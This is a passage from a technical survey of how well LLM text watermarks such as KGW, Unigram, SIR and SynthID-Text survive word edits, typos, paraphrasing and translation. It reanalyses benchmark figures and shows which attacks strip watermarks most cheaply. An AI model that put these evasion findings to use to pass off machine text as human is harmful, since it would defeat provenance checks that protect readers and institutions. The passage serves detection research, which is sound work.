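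This calculation assumes that the detector is given the message in advance. In the procedure that Kim and colleagues describe, the detector instead estimates the message from the blocks and then checks the same blocks against that estimate. With 64 possible messages, a random block has about an 11% chance of matching one of them, and it would then pass the check. At the default setting of one matching block, such a detector would flag nearly every unwatermarked text, so the measured rates probably come from a detector that had the message in advance.

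Yan and Murawaki tested how much tokenization mismatches alone contribute. They modified the generator so that it goes back and chooses another token whenever a mismatch persists. This removes mismatches from the original text but can't prevent those that the substitutes create. The average KGW score after the attack rose from 4.59 to 4.82 at ε = 0.2 and only from 2.57 to 2.58 at ε = 0.4, so mismatches in the original text account for little of the loss.

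### Plotting detection against quality

The same ε can describe very different edits, so researchers can compare attacks more easily by plotting detection against damage to the text. For each scheme, they attack the same texts at several strengths and plot one point per strength, with quality loss on the horizontal axis and the TPR at a fixed FPR on the vertical axis. They can also label each point with its ε. A scheme whose curve lies above another's throughout is more robust to that attack at every level of quality loss plotted.

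Kirchenbauer and colleagues used a similar plot of average z-score and perplexity to compare watermark settings on unattacked text, and the same kind of plot works for attacks. Among their sampled texts, a small green list (γ = 0.1) gave the best trade-off.

The published figures allow a rough version of the comparison. If an attack that nominally replaces a fraction ε of the tokens multiplies the perplexity by r, each nominal replacement lowers the probability of the text by an average factor of r^(1/ε).

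| Study | ε | Perplexity multiplied by | Factor per nominal replacement | Result after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, sampling | 0.2 | 1.07 | 1.4 | 91.6% of messages recovered |
| Jiang and colleagues, beam search | 0.2 | 1.13 | 1.9 | 94.6% of messages recovered |
| Kirchenbauer and colleagues | 0.3 | 3 | 40 | TPR of 35.3% at z > 4 |
| Yan and Murawaki, KGW | 0.2 | 9 | 60,000 | AUC of 0.982 |
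| Yan and Murawaki, KGW | 0.4 | 23 | 2,600 | AUC of 0.878 |

The factors span more than four orders of magnitude, so they differ far more than the values of ε do. The factors are approximate because each team used a different model to compute perplexity. Jiang and colleagues used LLaMA-3-70B, Kirchenbauer and colleagues used OPT-2.7B, and Yan and Murawaki used the model that had written the text. A fair plot requires perplexity computed by the same model for all schemes, preferably one that neither wrote the text nor proposed the substitutes.

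Such a plot should also include a measure of how much the text's meaning changes. Hoang and colleagues computed the similarity between embeddings of watermarked and unwatermarked answers to see how much the watermark changed the content. The same measure can compare a text before and after an attack. The quality axis should use unwatermarked text as its baseline, because a scheme with δ = 10 may damage the text more than the attack does.

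The plot's quality axis also has a natural limit. Kirchenbauer and colleagues assume that the attacker has access to a weaker model without a watermark. If removing the watermark makes the text no better than that model's output, they count the watermark as successful because the attacker has gained nothing. Detection rates beyond that level of damage therefore matter little, even at a large ε.

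## Benchmarks that put many schemes through the same attacks

The experiments described so far differ in model, text length, threshold and attack, so a scheme can look robust in one paper only because it faced a weaker attack. A shared benchmark removes some of these differences by using the same program to generate, attack and test every scheme's texts. WaterPark (Liang et al., Findings of EMNLP 2025) does this for a wide range of word-level attacks.

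### WaterPark's design and results

Liang and colleagues generated text with three models, OPT-1.3B, a Llama 3 model and Qwen2.5-14B, on five datasets: web pages, short stories, general questions, legal questions and summaries of research papers. For unwatermarked text, they used human answers to the same prompts, and they set each detector's threshold for a false positive rate of 1%. They then ran a dozen attacks, from lowercasing every word to rewriting the whole text.

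Four of the attacks work at the word level: replacing words with synonyms from the WordNet thesaurus, replacing words with common misspellings, changing letters to make typos, and swapping the positions of two words. The table gives the TPR for Qwen2.5-14B's summaries, with WaterPark's label for each scheme in brackets.

| Scheme | No attack | Synonyms | Misspellings | Swaps | Typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
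| KGW (TGRL) | 99.3% | 88.7% | 91.5% | 42.9% | 22.2% |
| Unigram (UG) | 99.3% | 97.6% | 73.8% | 92.9% | 93.0% |
| Scheme of Kuditipudi and colleagues (RDF) | 99.9% | 99.1% | 99.3% | 97.6% | 97.9% |
| Gumbel trick (GO) | 99.6% | 98.6% | 99.6% | 98.2% | 95.6% |
| γ-reweight (UB) | 98.0% | 92.1% | 100% | 0% | 3.3% |
| SIR | 97.8% | 44.0% | 56.0% | 32.0% | 32.0% |

SynthID-Text reached 91.9% under synonym replacement, close to KGW. All of these schemes except SIR still detected most texts after this attack. Rates varied much more under typos, from 3.3% to 97.9%.

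Some of these rates seem to come from few texts. SIR's fourteen post-attack rates on the Qwen summaries are all multiples of 0.02, as they would be with 50 texts. Ten of Unigram's fourteen are multiples of 1/42 and the other four are multiples of 1/114, so its synonym rate would be 41 texts out of 42 and its typo rate 106 out of 114. With 50 texts, SIR's rate of 44% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

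On the other two models, Liang and colleagues used web text. Each cell gives the TPR without an attack, after synonyms and after typos.

| Scheme | OPT-1.3B | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| KGW | 99.2%; 99.6%; 78.8% | 89.6%; 81.8%; 34.0% |
| Unigram | 96.4%; 96.5%; 88.4% | 81.4%; 75.0%; 35.7% |
| Scheme of Kuditipudi and colleagues | 99.6%; 99.0%; 96.1% | 79.0%; 73.8%; 88.8% |
| Gumbel trick | 99.8%; 99.6%; 85.2% | 99.6%; 98.9%; 55.6% |
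| SIR | 95.4%; 93.6%; 56.6% | 56.6%; 6.4%; 1.0% |

Most schemes did worse on Llama 3 even before any attack. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the model's more predictable text. Its perplexity on the same test passages was about 6, compared with 12 for OPT-1.3B, so the watermark had fewer likely tokens to choose from.

They conclude that the schemes rank in the same order on every model. This is only partly true for synonym replacement, where KGW detected more texts than Unigram on OPT-1.3B and Llama 3 but fewer on Qwen2.5-14B. One entry must be wrong or very noisy, because typos cannot raise the detection rate of Kuditipudi and colleagues' scheme from 79.0% to 88.8%.

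### How strong the attacks were

Liang and colleagues do not state what share of the words their synonym, misspelling, typo and swap attacks changed. They ran only the Dipper paraphrasing attack at a series of stated strengths. Each word-level column therefore gives results for one unknown ε, and WaterPark has no curve of detection against ε for token replacement.

The detection rates allow a rough estimate of ε. If scores have a standard deviation of 1, a TPR at an FPR of 1% corresponds to an average z-score of 2.33 + Φ⁻¹(TPR), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. By this formula, KGW's average on Llama 3 fell from 3.59 to 3.23 after synonym replacement, or 90% of its original value. With h = 1, the rule for random replacement gives (1 − ε)² = 0.90, so ε is about 5%. Unigram's average fell from 3.22 to 3.00, which gives a fairly similar ε of about 7%.

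For typos, the same calculation gives about 27% from KGW and 39% from Unigram. If the scores spread twice as widely, the estimates rise to 8–11% for synonyms and 44–61% for typos. Either way, the typo attack did several times as much damage as the synonym attack. Typos also split words into extra tokens, which probably accounts for part of the difference. The gap between KGW's 88.7% and 22.2% on the Qwen summaries doesn't show that one typo harms the watermark more than one synonym, because the program may also have changed more words in the typo attack.

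Swaps are easier to interpret because they change only the order of the words. On Llama 3 they cut KGW's TPR from 89.6% to 40.8%, while Unigram's stayed about the same, at 84.3% compared with 81.4%. This is expected in theory, since a swap changes the context of KGW's tokens but not the colour of any token under Unigram's fixed list.

Other papers state their attack strengths in a sentence or two. *Flip, Don't Shuffle* (2026), which tests a faster way to draw KGW's green lists, covers 19 attack settings, including changing 1–20% of the characters, deleting 10–30% of the words and having T5 replace 10–20% of them. *ChainMark* describes its attack in enough detail to reproduce: it replaces 20% of the tokens, rounded up and chosen at random, with tokens drawn uniformly from the vocabulary.

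Liang and colleagues also ran attacks in pairs. Swaps combined with typos lowered KGW's TPR by 65 points more than a single attack, and the Gumbel scheme's by 83 points. Unigram lost only 8 more points, and the scheme of Kuditipudi and colleagues lost 27. Liang and colleagues suggest that the two attacks reinforce each other because typos disturb the tokenization and swaps disturb the order. Much of the extra loss may also come from the two effects multiplying. If each attack alone leaves half of the z-score, both together leave a quarter, which can push a text from safely above the threshold to well below it.

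### Context, signal strength and detector design

Liang and colleagues explain the ranking by three design choices. The first is how much the randomness depends on earlier tokens. To isolate this effect, they compare KGW with Unigram, which held up better under most attacks. However, the two schemes' default settings differ in γ as well, with 0.25 for KGW and 0.5 for Unigram.

Schemes also differ in how much evidence each token carries. The Gumbel trick and the scheme of Kuditipudi and colleagues choose the next token entirely from the key and the model's probabilities, while KGW only biases a random draw. On unattacked OPT-1.3B text, the first two schemes detected every text at 20 tokens, and Unigram detected about half.

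This strong initial signal can offset a wide context. WaterPark's Gumbel scheme hashes the three preceding tokens (h = 3), so replacing one token spoils the signal at four positions. A detector that catches nearly every text at 20 tokens must have an average score of about 4 at that length, which grows to about 12.6 at 200 tokens. Random replacement would have to reach 25% to bring the Gumbel scheme's average back down to 4. It would have to reach 14% for a scheme with the same context but Unigram's weaker signal, and 46% for Unigram itself, which uses no context (h = 0).

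The third is the detector. Liang and colleagues think that the scheme of Kuditipudi and colleagues does better than the Gumbel scheme because its detector can realign an edited text. But it also doesn't hash the context to get its randomness, as the Gumbel scheme does, and that should help it survive with any detector. WaterPark's settings give the Kuditipudi scheme 50 random lists. If these are the lists for its permutation test, its p-values can't go below 1/51, or about 2%, so the threshold for an FPR of 1% must come from raw scores on human text.

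Liang and colleagues' test of a scheme called UPV is closer to a controlled comparison. UPV uses one neural network to choose its green lists and another to detect the watermark, and they also tested it with an ordinary counting detector. The counting detector did slightly better when words were replaced with synonyms or misspelled, and both detectors failed under heavy paraphrasing.

A detector can also recover some of the lost signal by giving more weight to tokens that had more entropy. In place of the plain green count, it computes

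z = Σ w_i (g_i − γ) / √(γ(1 − γ) Σ w_i²)

where g_i is 1 for a green token and 0 for a red one, and the weight w_i grows with the entropy at that position. This raised KGW's TPR under typos from 22.2% to 47.2% in WaterPark.

The gain comes from ignoring positions that add noise but no evidence. If a share d of the tokens carries all of the evidence, in equal amounts, then counting only those tokens raises the average z-score by a factor of 1/√d. Under the same normal approximation as before, going from 22.2% to 47.2% means that the average score rose by about 45%, as if roughly half of the tokens had carried no evidence. The weights don't repair the positions that the attack damaged. The detector also needs a language model to estimate the entropy, so KGW can no longer be tested without one.

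### γ-reweight and DiPmark

In the experiments with MCMARK, γ-reweight and DiPmark lost their signal equally fast. In WaterPark, their results differ widely, and γ-reweight has the lowest rates in the table above for swaps and typos.

The most likely reason is the choice of detector. Chen and colleagues counted green tokens for both schemes. WaterPark also counts them for DiPmark, but for γ-reweight it uses the likelihood-ratio test of the scheme's designers, which requires the original model. This test adds up log(p̃/p) over all tokens, where p̃ and p are a token's probabilities under the watermarked and original models.

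Such a test works well on unedited text but badly on edited text. Since γ-reweight removes one half of the distribution and doubles the other, an intact token adds log 2, or 0.69, to the score. Where an edit has changed the list, the token falls in the removed half about half of the time. Its watermarked probability is then zero, and log 0 is minus infinity, so a single such token would outweigh a whole page of intact ones. Liang and colleagues also describe a more robust variant, which they seem to have used, given the rate of 92.1% under synonyms. But even with a limited penalty, the test still loses evidence at damaged positions, while a green count neither gains nor loses evidence there on average.

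A second difference is the type of watermark, which WaterPark's list of settings gives as "delta". In the designers' terms, this means δ-reweight, a related scheme (the δ here is unrelated to the bias). δ-reweight uses the key to draw one token and raises its probability to 100%, so at a damaged position nearly every token has a watermarked probability of zero. The row that WaterPark labels UB therefore reports a different scheme with a different detector, and it is not evidence against the equal decay in the MCMARK experiments.

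### SIR and the MarkLLM toolkit

In WaterPark, synonym substitution cut SIR's true positive rate from 97.8% to 44.0% on Qwen2.5-14B and from 56.6% to 6.4% on Llama 3, even though SIR is designed to withstand it.

SIR did much better in a second set of measurements, reported in *MARKLLM* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2024). The paper presents an open-source toolkit that implements nine watermarking schemes behind one interface, with programs for attacking texts and measuring their quality. Two of the team, Leyi Pan and Aiwei Liu, also designed SIR. The team had Llama-7B continue 200 web texts by 200 tokens each and used the human originals as unwatermarked text. Under WordNet synonym replacement, SIR had a TPR of 94.5%, compared with 92.0% for KGW.

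These TPRs are at a different FPR from WaterPark's. For each scheme and attack, Pan and colleagues picked the threshold that gave the highest F1 score, which combines the TPR with the share of flagged texts that really are watermarked. They report the F1 score but not the FPR. With equal numbers of watermarked and unwatermarked texts, it follows from the other two:

FPR = 2·TPR/F1 − 1 − TPR

The last column of the table converts the results to an FPR of 1%, assuming normal scores with equal spread.

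| Scheme | TPR under synonyms | F1 | Implied FPR | Estimated TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram | 99.0% | 0.990 | 1% | 99% |
| EXP-edit | 98.3% | 0.972 | 4% | 94% |
| Gumbel trick | 94.5% | 0.950 | 4.5% | 83% |
| SIR | 94.5% | 0.940 | 6.5% | 78% |
| KGW with entropy weights | 93.0% | 0.921 | 9% | 69% |
| KGW | 92.0% | 0.915 | 9% | 66% |

KGW's 92.0% therefore comes with about 18 false alarms in 200 human texts, whereas its best threshold without an attack produced none. Choosing a new threshold after each attack hides part of the damage, and a provider can't do this because it doesn't know in advance how a text has been edited. Pan and colleagues also offer thresholds for a fixed FPR of 1% or 10% but didn't use them for the attacks. Like Liang and colleagues, they don't report the share of words replaced.

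Entropy weighting improved KGW by only about three points here, much less than in WaterPark. The attack was different, and entropy was probably spread more evenly across Llama-7B's text than across Qwen2.5-14B's, leaving fewer low-entropy positions to ignore.

Neither the threshold nor the strength of the watermark explains SIR's results in WaterPark. Even the estimate of 78% at an FPR of 1% is far above WaterPark's 44.0% and 6.4%. WaterPark uses δ = 1 for SIR, but SIR adds δ to some tokens and subtracts it from others, so the gap between favoured and disfavoured tokens is the same as in KGW with δ = 2.

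WaterPark's figures suggest a technical fault in SIR's results. On Llama 3, replacing phrases such as "I am" with "I'm" cut SIR's TPR from 56.6% to 6.6%, although it changes only a few tokens. All seven light attacks left TPR between 1.0% and 7.8%. On OPT-1.3B, the same contractions did not lower SIR's TPR. The more likely cause is a step that treats attacked texts differently from unattacked ones on the newer models. If small shifts in meaning flipped SIR's lists instead, the damage should vary more between attacks and also appear on OPT-1.3B. SIR's results on those newer models are therefore weak evidence about its design.

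### Unigram and MarkMyWords

Liang and colleagues report that their benchmark, WaterPark, overturns several earlier conclusions. One, which they attribute to the older benchmark MarkMyWords, is that Unigram is "not robust due to its context-free design". WaterPark shows the reverse under most attacks.

In *Mark My Words*, Piet, Sitawarin and colleagues (2023) had Llama-2-7B-chat write 300 texts of up to 1,024 tokens: book reports, short stories and fake news articles. They tested four ways of choosing tokens, including KGW's bias and the Gumbel trick, with more than 1,200 combinations of settings. Their main measure is watermark size, the number of tokens needed to detect the watermark at an FPR of 2%. They ran the detector on longer and longer openings of each text, recorded the length of the first one flagged, and took the median over all texts.

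The median is easy to interpret and doesn't depend on the length of the model's answers. But it is somewhat optimistic because the detector tests the text at every length. The probability that it flags some opening portion of a human text is therefore far above 2%, and a watermarked text can also cross the threshold early by chance.

At temperatures from 0 to 0.7, KGW had the smallest size, about 60 to 80 tokens. At γ = 0.5, a size of 80 means only about 61% of the tokens were green. These settings had h = 3, so by the rule for random replacement, a size of 80 tokens would grow to about 190 at ε = 0.1 and about 480 at ε = 0.2.

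For attacked texts, Piet and colleagues used a second measure, because many attacks defeat the detector on more than half of the texts, which makes the median size infinite. They ran eight attacks, including synonyms, typos, misspellings and random swaps, on a third of the texts. For each attack, they plotted the share of texts still detected against the share of text quality retained. Llama-2 scored quality on a 100-point scale. They had tried perplexity first, but it gave better scores to repetitive text.

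An attacker can leave a text alone, which keeps all of its quality and its watermark, or destroy it, which removes both. These two options are the ends of a diagonal line on the plot, and better attacks lie below it. Piet and colleagues drew the curve beneath all the points. Tamper resistance is twice the area under this curve. It equals 1 if no attack does better than leaving some texts alone at random and destroying the rest, and it falls towards 0 as attacks remove the watermark with little loss of quality.

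Piet and colleagues' results don't support the conclusion that Liang and colleagues attribute to them. Tamper resistance fell as the context width h grew, which favours Unigram (h = 0). Piet and colleagues left h = 0 out of their comparison of hashed contexts with secret lists only because the two are identical at that width, where every position gets the same random value. They recommended h = 3 because narrower contexts lowered text quality. WaterPark's result for Unigram therefore agrees with the older data.

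The two benchmarks disagree about which scheme is strongest. KGW beat the Gumbel trick in MarkMyWords, except at a temperature of 1, but lost to it in nearly every column of WaterPark. Much of the difference comes from the settings. MarkMyWords tuned KGW's bias δ for each temperature and chose 4 or 5 at temperatures up to 0.7. A bias that size multiplies a green token's odds by about 55 or 150, compared with about 7 for WaterPark's δ = 2. MarkMyWords also added the bias before dividing by the temperature, so at 0.3 a bias of 5 acts like one of nearly 17. The Gumbel trick has no bias to raise, and because it preserves the model's probabilities, it can embed only a weak watermark at low temperatures, where the model's choice of token is almost fixed.

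Default settings vary in newer studies too. *Rethinking LLM Watermark Detection in Black-Box Settings* (2026) runs KGW with γ = 0.5 (WaterPark uses 0.25), and its SynthID-Text setup hashes four tokens, twice as many as the setup in the tests of layered watermarks. The median text length was about 507 tokens in the MCMARK experiments and 200 in Pan and colleagues', a difference that by itself changes a z-score by a factor of 1.6.

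### A quality limit and a withdrawn comparison

The ranking of attacks can also depend on whether a benchmark requires the attacked text to meet a quality standard. *MarkSec* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared attacks on six kinds of watermark and counted a success only when the text both escaped detection and passed an automatic quality check. An attack that rewrites only the most surprising stretches of a text removed the most watermarks, but plain rewriting by a language model ranked higher once quality counted.

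Such a check is easy to get wrong, as Li (2026) found with his own results in *Tokenization-Invariant Watermarking*. To reduce the damage from typos, he proposes a watermark for bytes, the units in which computers store letters. The detector deletes spaces and invisible characters, then hashes each byte to decide which of the 256 possible values are green in the next position. Because the detector never splits the text into tokens, one changed byte affects at most two positions.

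Li tested this with a genetic algorithm that improves a population of 40 candidate edits over 30 generations. It combines typos, deletions, swaps, invisible characters and look-alike letters, searching for the version with the lowest detector score. Li then had the algorithm choose among the candidates under a perplexity limit and compared how well the watermarks survived.

Li withdrew that comparison in October 2026 because the detector scores stored during the search did not match the scores of the saved texts. In his earlier runs, the program made random choices when turning a list of edits into a text, so one list could produce several texts, which probably caused the mismatch. Such an error tends to make the attack look stronger than it is. The search keeps the lowest of about 1,200 scores, and if the scores vary at random, the lowest is partly luck and will not reappear when the detector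 scores the saved text. The exaggeration also differs between schemes, so it can change their ranking. Li's newer tests always build the same text from the same list of edits.

The perplexity limit also left many texts unchanged. The program returned the original text in 110 of 128 cases when perplexity was capped at 1.25 times the original, in 31 cases at 1.5 times, and in one case at twice the original. At the strictest limit, a detection rate "after the attack" would mostly have measured unattacked text, and every scheme would have looked robust. Two language models that compared each attacked text with its original never consistently preferred the attacked one.

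Li's remaining comparison has no quality limit. On Qwen3-8B text, with edits to 5% of the words, the byte-level watermark had an AUC of 0.530. Unigram had 0.410, even with a defence that deletes suspicious characters, and KGW had at most 0.274. An AUC below 0.5 means that watermarked texts tended to score lower than unwatermarked ones after the attack. The search can cause this because it has access to the detector's score.

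The byte-level scheme therefore lost the least, but its detector did little better than chance after the attack. The schemes' AUCs already differed before the attack, at 0.754 for the byte-level scheme, 0.799 for Unigram and 0.857 for KGW. Li warns that he did not match the settings for detection or quality.

Li also tested a version of Kuditipudi and colleagues' watermark. He calls it EXP-edit but describes the sampling method of ITS-edit. Its AUC on 64 unattacked texts was 0.474, no better than chance, whereas WaterPark's version detected 99.9% of Qwen2.5-14B's summaries. He attributes the low AUC to the low entropy of answers to instructions. After the attack the AUC was 0.098, but he draws no conclusion about robustness because the detector had not found the watermark even before the attack.

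## Rewriting by people and machines, and watermarks in use

A detection rate at ε = 0.2 measures how often a watermark is detected after a program has changed one token in five. Someone who wants to pass off a model's answer as their own instead rewords some sentences, merges or cuts others, and leaves a few alone. Researchers have therefore also tested watermarks on text rewritten by people, paraphrasing models and translation programs. This kind of rewriting has no set ε, and the damage to the watermark often doesn't match that of random replacement at any single ε.

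### Rewriting by human writers

The team that introduced KGW ran the best-known test of this kind. In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) paid 14 graduate students to remove the watermark from passages by rewording them while keeping the meaning and approximate length. Three of the best performers won a $100 gift certificate. On an automatic similarity measure, every student's work scored far above the level that the measure's designers expect of an expert paraphrase, so any student who escaped detection did not do so by changing the meaning.

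The passages were answers by Vicuna, a chat model, to questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Vicuna's text is predictable and therefore hard to watermark, so the researchers strengthened the watermark by raising δ from their usual 2 to 4, with γ = 0.25. From 2,758 questions they kept 60, choosing only answers longer than 200 tokens with z-scores above 9, because they reasoned that a weakly watermarked text would leave the writers little to remove. Such a strong bias makes the text less appealing to readers, however. In a separate comparison at the same settings, readers preferred the unwatermarked answer in 109 of 177 cases.

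On average, the detector found the watermark in the students' rewritten text after about 800 tokens, or roughly 500 words. The researchers give this figure for a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, but for individual writers they used a threshold of z = 4, which corresponds to about 3 in 100,000. The stricter rate requires z = 4.26 and therefore about 910 tokens.

The students varied widely in how much their rewording weakened the watermark. Two of them barely weakened it, and the detector needed only about 250 tokens to find it in their text. One strong paraphraser never submitted enough text for the watermark to be detected.

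An answer of 200 to 300 words is much shorter than 800 tokens, so the researchers combined the evidence from all the passages each student rewrote. Their result applies to someone who hands in several rewritten answers, and detection is much less reliable for a single one. If the z-score reaches 4 at 800 tokens, a 300-token passage scores about 2.4 on average. With a standard deviation of 1, only about 6% of such passages would pass the z > 4 test.

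The same figures allow a rough comparison with random replacement. A z-score of 4 over 800 tokens means that 31% of the tokens were green, compared with the 25% expected by chance. A 300-token answer that starts at z = 9 is 47.5% green. The students therefore left at most about 27% of the original excess of green tokens, which is what would remain at h = 1 after randomly replacing about half the tokens. This compares only the total damage, since nobody counted how many tokens the students changed.

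### Why the study measures the text needed

Kirchenbauer and colleagues argue that the amount of text a detector needs is a better measure of robustness than its accuracy at one length. Suppose an attack leaves the text slightly greener than chance, with a green share of γ(1 + r) instead of γ. The detector then reaches a z-score of z, on average, after

T = z²(1 − γ) / (r²γ)

tokens. With γ = 0.25 and z = 4, an excess of r = 24.5% gives 800 tokens, and an excess of 10% gives 4,800. Halving the excess quadruples the text needed. An attack that seems to have removed the watermark from a 200-token answer may only have postponed detection.

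Some excess usually survives because people reuse parts of the original. With h = 1, every surviving pair of neighbouring tokens keeps its evidence. Someone who rewords an answer will probably keep its names, its technical terms and a few convenient phrases, and a long word often consists of several tokens. This explanation is an inference from how the scheme works, as Kirchenbauer and colleagues did not count the surviving n-grams (runs of n consecutive tokens). However, the phrases a writer is most likely to keep, such as "carbon dioxide", often carry little evidence because the model had little choice of tokens there.

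The formula gives no guarantee if r is zero. An attacker with the key can make r zero by running a paraphrasing model that favours red tokens and adjusts as it goes, so that the final text has exactly the number of green tokens expected by chance. A paraphraser that reused none of the original pairs would also make r zero, unintentionally. When the researchers told GPT-3.5 to avoid the original pairs, it removed less of the watermark than when they asked it to rewrite the text as an expert copy-editor.

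Measuring detection against text length also shows how watermarks differ from other detectors. One alternative is retrieval, in which the provider stores everything its model writes and searches those records for similar text. Retrieval matched or beat the watermark against paraphrasing models. But when the researchers hid a short machine-written passage in a longer document, its similarity to the stored original fell as the document grew, while the watermark became steadily easier to detect.

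### Rewriting by language models

For the machine tests, LLaMA-7B wrote the texts with δ = 2, and GPT-3.5 or Dipper rewrote them completely. The AUC was above 0.999 before the rewriting. Rewriting lowered it by 0.05 to 0.15 at about 200 tokens, but it was back above 0.9 by 600 tokens.

If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, an AUC of 0.9 corresponds to a TPR of about 30% at an FPR of 1%, and an AUC of 0.85 corresponds to about 19%. Students removed more of the watermark than either model did, even though their texts started with a stronger watermark.

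GPT-3.5 also shortened texts of 600 and 1,000 tokens to about 300, despite instructions to keep the length. Halving a text lowers its z-score by 29% even if each remaining token carries as much watermark evidence as before, so part of the paraphraser's apparent effect came from shortening the text.

The choice of hash also affected detection after GPT-3.5's rewriting. When the seed depended on the sum of all the preceding tokens in the window, detection got worse as the window grew. Schemes that used only one token from the window were more robust. This agrees in direction with the (1 − ε)^(h+1) rule for random replacement.

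Newer paraphrasers have not changed the general pattern. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models (2025)* tests a watermark for models that do not write strictly from left to right. In its tests, GPT-5-mini paraphrased the texts and GPT-5-nano translated them into Chinese and back. Both attacks hurt detection at a 1% false positive rate, but the signal recovered with longer texts.

In WaterPark, Liang and colleagues tested Dipper and translation into French and back on Qwen2.5-14B's summaries. They also mixed watermarked text into human writing. The table gives the TPR at an FPR of 1% for schemes that all detected more than 99% of the unattacked texts. The labels on the Dipper columns give the setting for how much of the wording to change.

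| Scheme | Dipper, 20 | Dipper, 40 | French and back | One watermarked block, 25% of the document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 66.7% | 48.5% | 22.2% | 83.3% |
| SynthID-Text | 65.4% | 49.8% | 23.2% | 82.9% |
| Gumbel trick | 64.0% | 56.0% | 66.7% | 94.6% |
| Unigram | 97.6% | 87.7% | 92.1% | 71.4% |
| Scheme of Kuditipudi and colleagues | 90.5% | 73.8% | 97.8% | 93.2% |

Rewriting hurt schemes that hash the context the most, and KGW did worse after translation than when humans had written three quarters of the document.

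No single random replacement rate ε can reproduce these results. Converting the TPRs to average z-scores, as in the earlier estimates for WaterPark, makes the French round trip equivalent to randomly replacing about 43% of tokens for KGW but only 22% for Unigram. Translation probably keeps many words but changes their neighbours, which weakens the evidence for KGW but not for Unigram. The size of the gap is uncertain, since several of KGW's TPRs seem to be based on only 18 or 36 texts.

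The last row also conflicts with the discussion by Liang and colleagues, who describe the Kuditipudi scheme as more vulnerable to translation than to Dipper. By the measured rates, it is more vulnerable to Dipper.

### Translation into French and Russian

Kuditipudi and colleagues had already tested translation on their own schemes, using news text from OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B. After translation into French and back, EXP did about as well as EXP-edit. Unlike EXP-edit, EXP can't skip inserted or deleted tokens, so some stretches of text must have come back intact.

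One of their examples, a passage about health care, shows this. The translator dropped a sentence and turned "soft on dependency" into "gentle on addiction", but it kept the phrase "harder and more expensive than ever to get socialized medicine" word for word. The first 50 tokens of the result gave a p-value of 0.0002, the lowest possible in this test.

Translation through Russian did more damage. Only EXP-edit still detected the watermark reliably at p < 0.05. For EXP and KGW, longer texts brought little improvement and sometimes made detection worse, whereas the formula for T predicts that detection improves with length if the surviving excess stays constant. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that longer texts are more ambiguous to translate. For EXP, another, simpler explanation is that each inserted or deleted word puts the rest of the text out of step with the secret list, and longer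 texts contain more insertions and deletions.

They read only a few translations to check whether they kept the original meaning, so some of the damage may come from translations too poor to use. That would make the schemes look less robust than they are. Better translation programs could also preserve the meaning while changing more of the wording.

### What ε leaves out

Wu and colleagues attacked the same four schemes with random edits and with paraphrasing at ε = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and measured nearly the same AUC for both attacks at each ε. This seems to show that ε alone is enough to describe an attack's strength.

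| Scheme | Random, ε = 0.2 | Paraphrase, ε = 0.2 | Random, ε = 0.3 | Paraphrase, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 0.952 | 0.947 | 0.803 | 0.816 |
| DiPmark, α = 0.45 | 0.952 | 0.950 | 0.806 | 0.822 |
| Scheme of Kuditipudi and colleagues | 0.898 | 0.901 | 0.782 | 0.771 |
| Scheme of Hu and colleagues | 0.839 | 0.833 | 0.757 | 0.766 |

The AUCs in each pair differ by at most 0.016. With about 500 texts on each side, an AUC near 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.014, so the two attacks are statistically indistinguishable.

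Wu and colleagues' results don't show that paraphrasing in general behaves like random replacement. They describe both attacks only as manipulating a share ε of the tokens, name no paraphrasing model, and don't explain how they held paraphrasing to exactly 10%, 20% or 30%. A method that rewords a fixed share of scattered tokens would do about the same damage as random edits. A person or model that rewrites a whole passage has no such limit, and the share of changed tokens can be measured only afterwards.

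Even an exact count misses the position of the edits. Take this sentence of twenty words, with one token per word:

*The committee met on Tuesday and approved the new budget after a short debate about road repairs near the school.*

An editor who prefers shorter words might change four of them in different places:

*The panel met on Tuesday and passed the new budget after a brief debate about road works near the school.*

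Another editor might rewrite a single phrase, also changing four words:

*The committee met on Tuesday and approved the new budget following some brief discussion about road repairs near the school.*

Both edits have ε = 0.2. The table shows how many of the twenty positions keep their evidence, assuming the text before the sentence is unchanged. The last column is the average for random replacement.

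| Context width | Four scattered words | One four-word phrase | Random replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| h = 0 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| h = 1 | 12 | 15 | 12.8 |
| h = 2 | 8 | 14 | 10.2 |
| h = 4 | 2 | 12 | 6.6 |

With h = 4, the scattered edits leave two usable positions, while the rewritten phrase leaves twelve because the damage from neighbouring edits overlaps. The same overlap occurred in Corradetti's simulations.

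Copying a passage into a longer document is the extreme case of clustering. Kirchenbauer and colleagues put 150 watermarked tokens into a human-written text to make a 600-token document, and the AUC stayed above 0.95 even though three quarters of the tokens carried no watermark. If an attacker had instead replaced three quarters of a watermarked text at random, only about 6% of the score would have remained at h = 1. The copied block is intact, so it keeps nearly all of its own evidence, or about 25% of what a fully watermarked document of the same length would have.

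A detector can exploit such clusters. The researchers' WinMax test computes the z-score of every continuous stretch of the text and reports the highest. It clearly outperformed the ordinary test when only 10% of the document carried the watermark. Because the highest of many scores is often large by chance, the threshold has to be set using scores on human writing, and the test raises more false alarms on short texts.

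ε also measures reordering poorly. If an editor swaps two neighbouring sentences, a position-by-position comparison finds that nearly every token in them has changed, but a comparison of the words used finds no change. The swap does little damage to a hashed scheme, because only the first h tokens of each moved sentence and of the sentence after them have a new context, a total of 3h positions. It can do more damage to EXP-edit and ITS-edit, because their detector relies on the tokens being in the order of the secret list.

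Changes in length also matter, because two paraphrases that keep the same number of original tokens could get different z-scores if one halves the text and the other doubles it.

The unit of editing can also be misleading. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues reported in 2025 that small character-level changes can affect several tokens at once.

### SynthID-Text in Gemini

Google's SynthID-Text was, as far as its designers knew, the first text watermark of this kind in a large public service. Before adopting it, they sent a random share of Gemini queries to a watermarked version of the model and the same number to the ordinary one. They then compared how often users clicked thumbs-up and thumbs-down on about 20 million responses from the two models.

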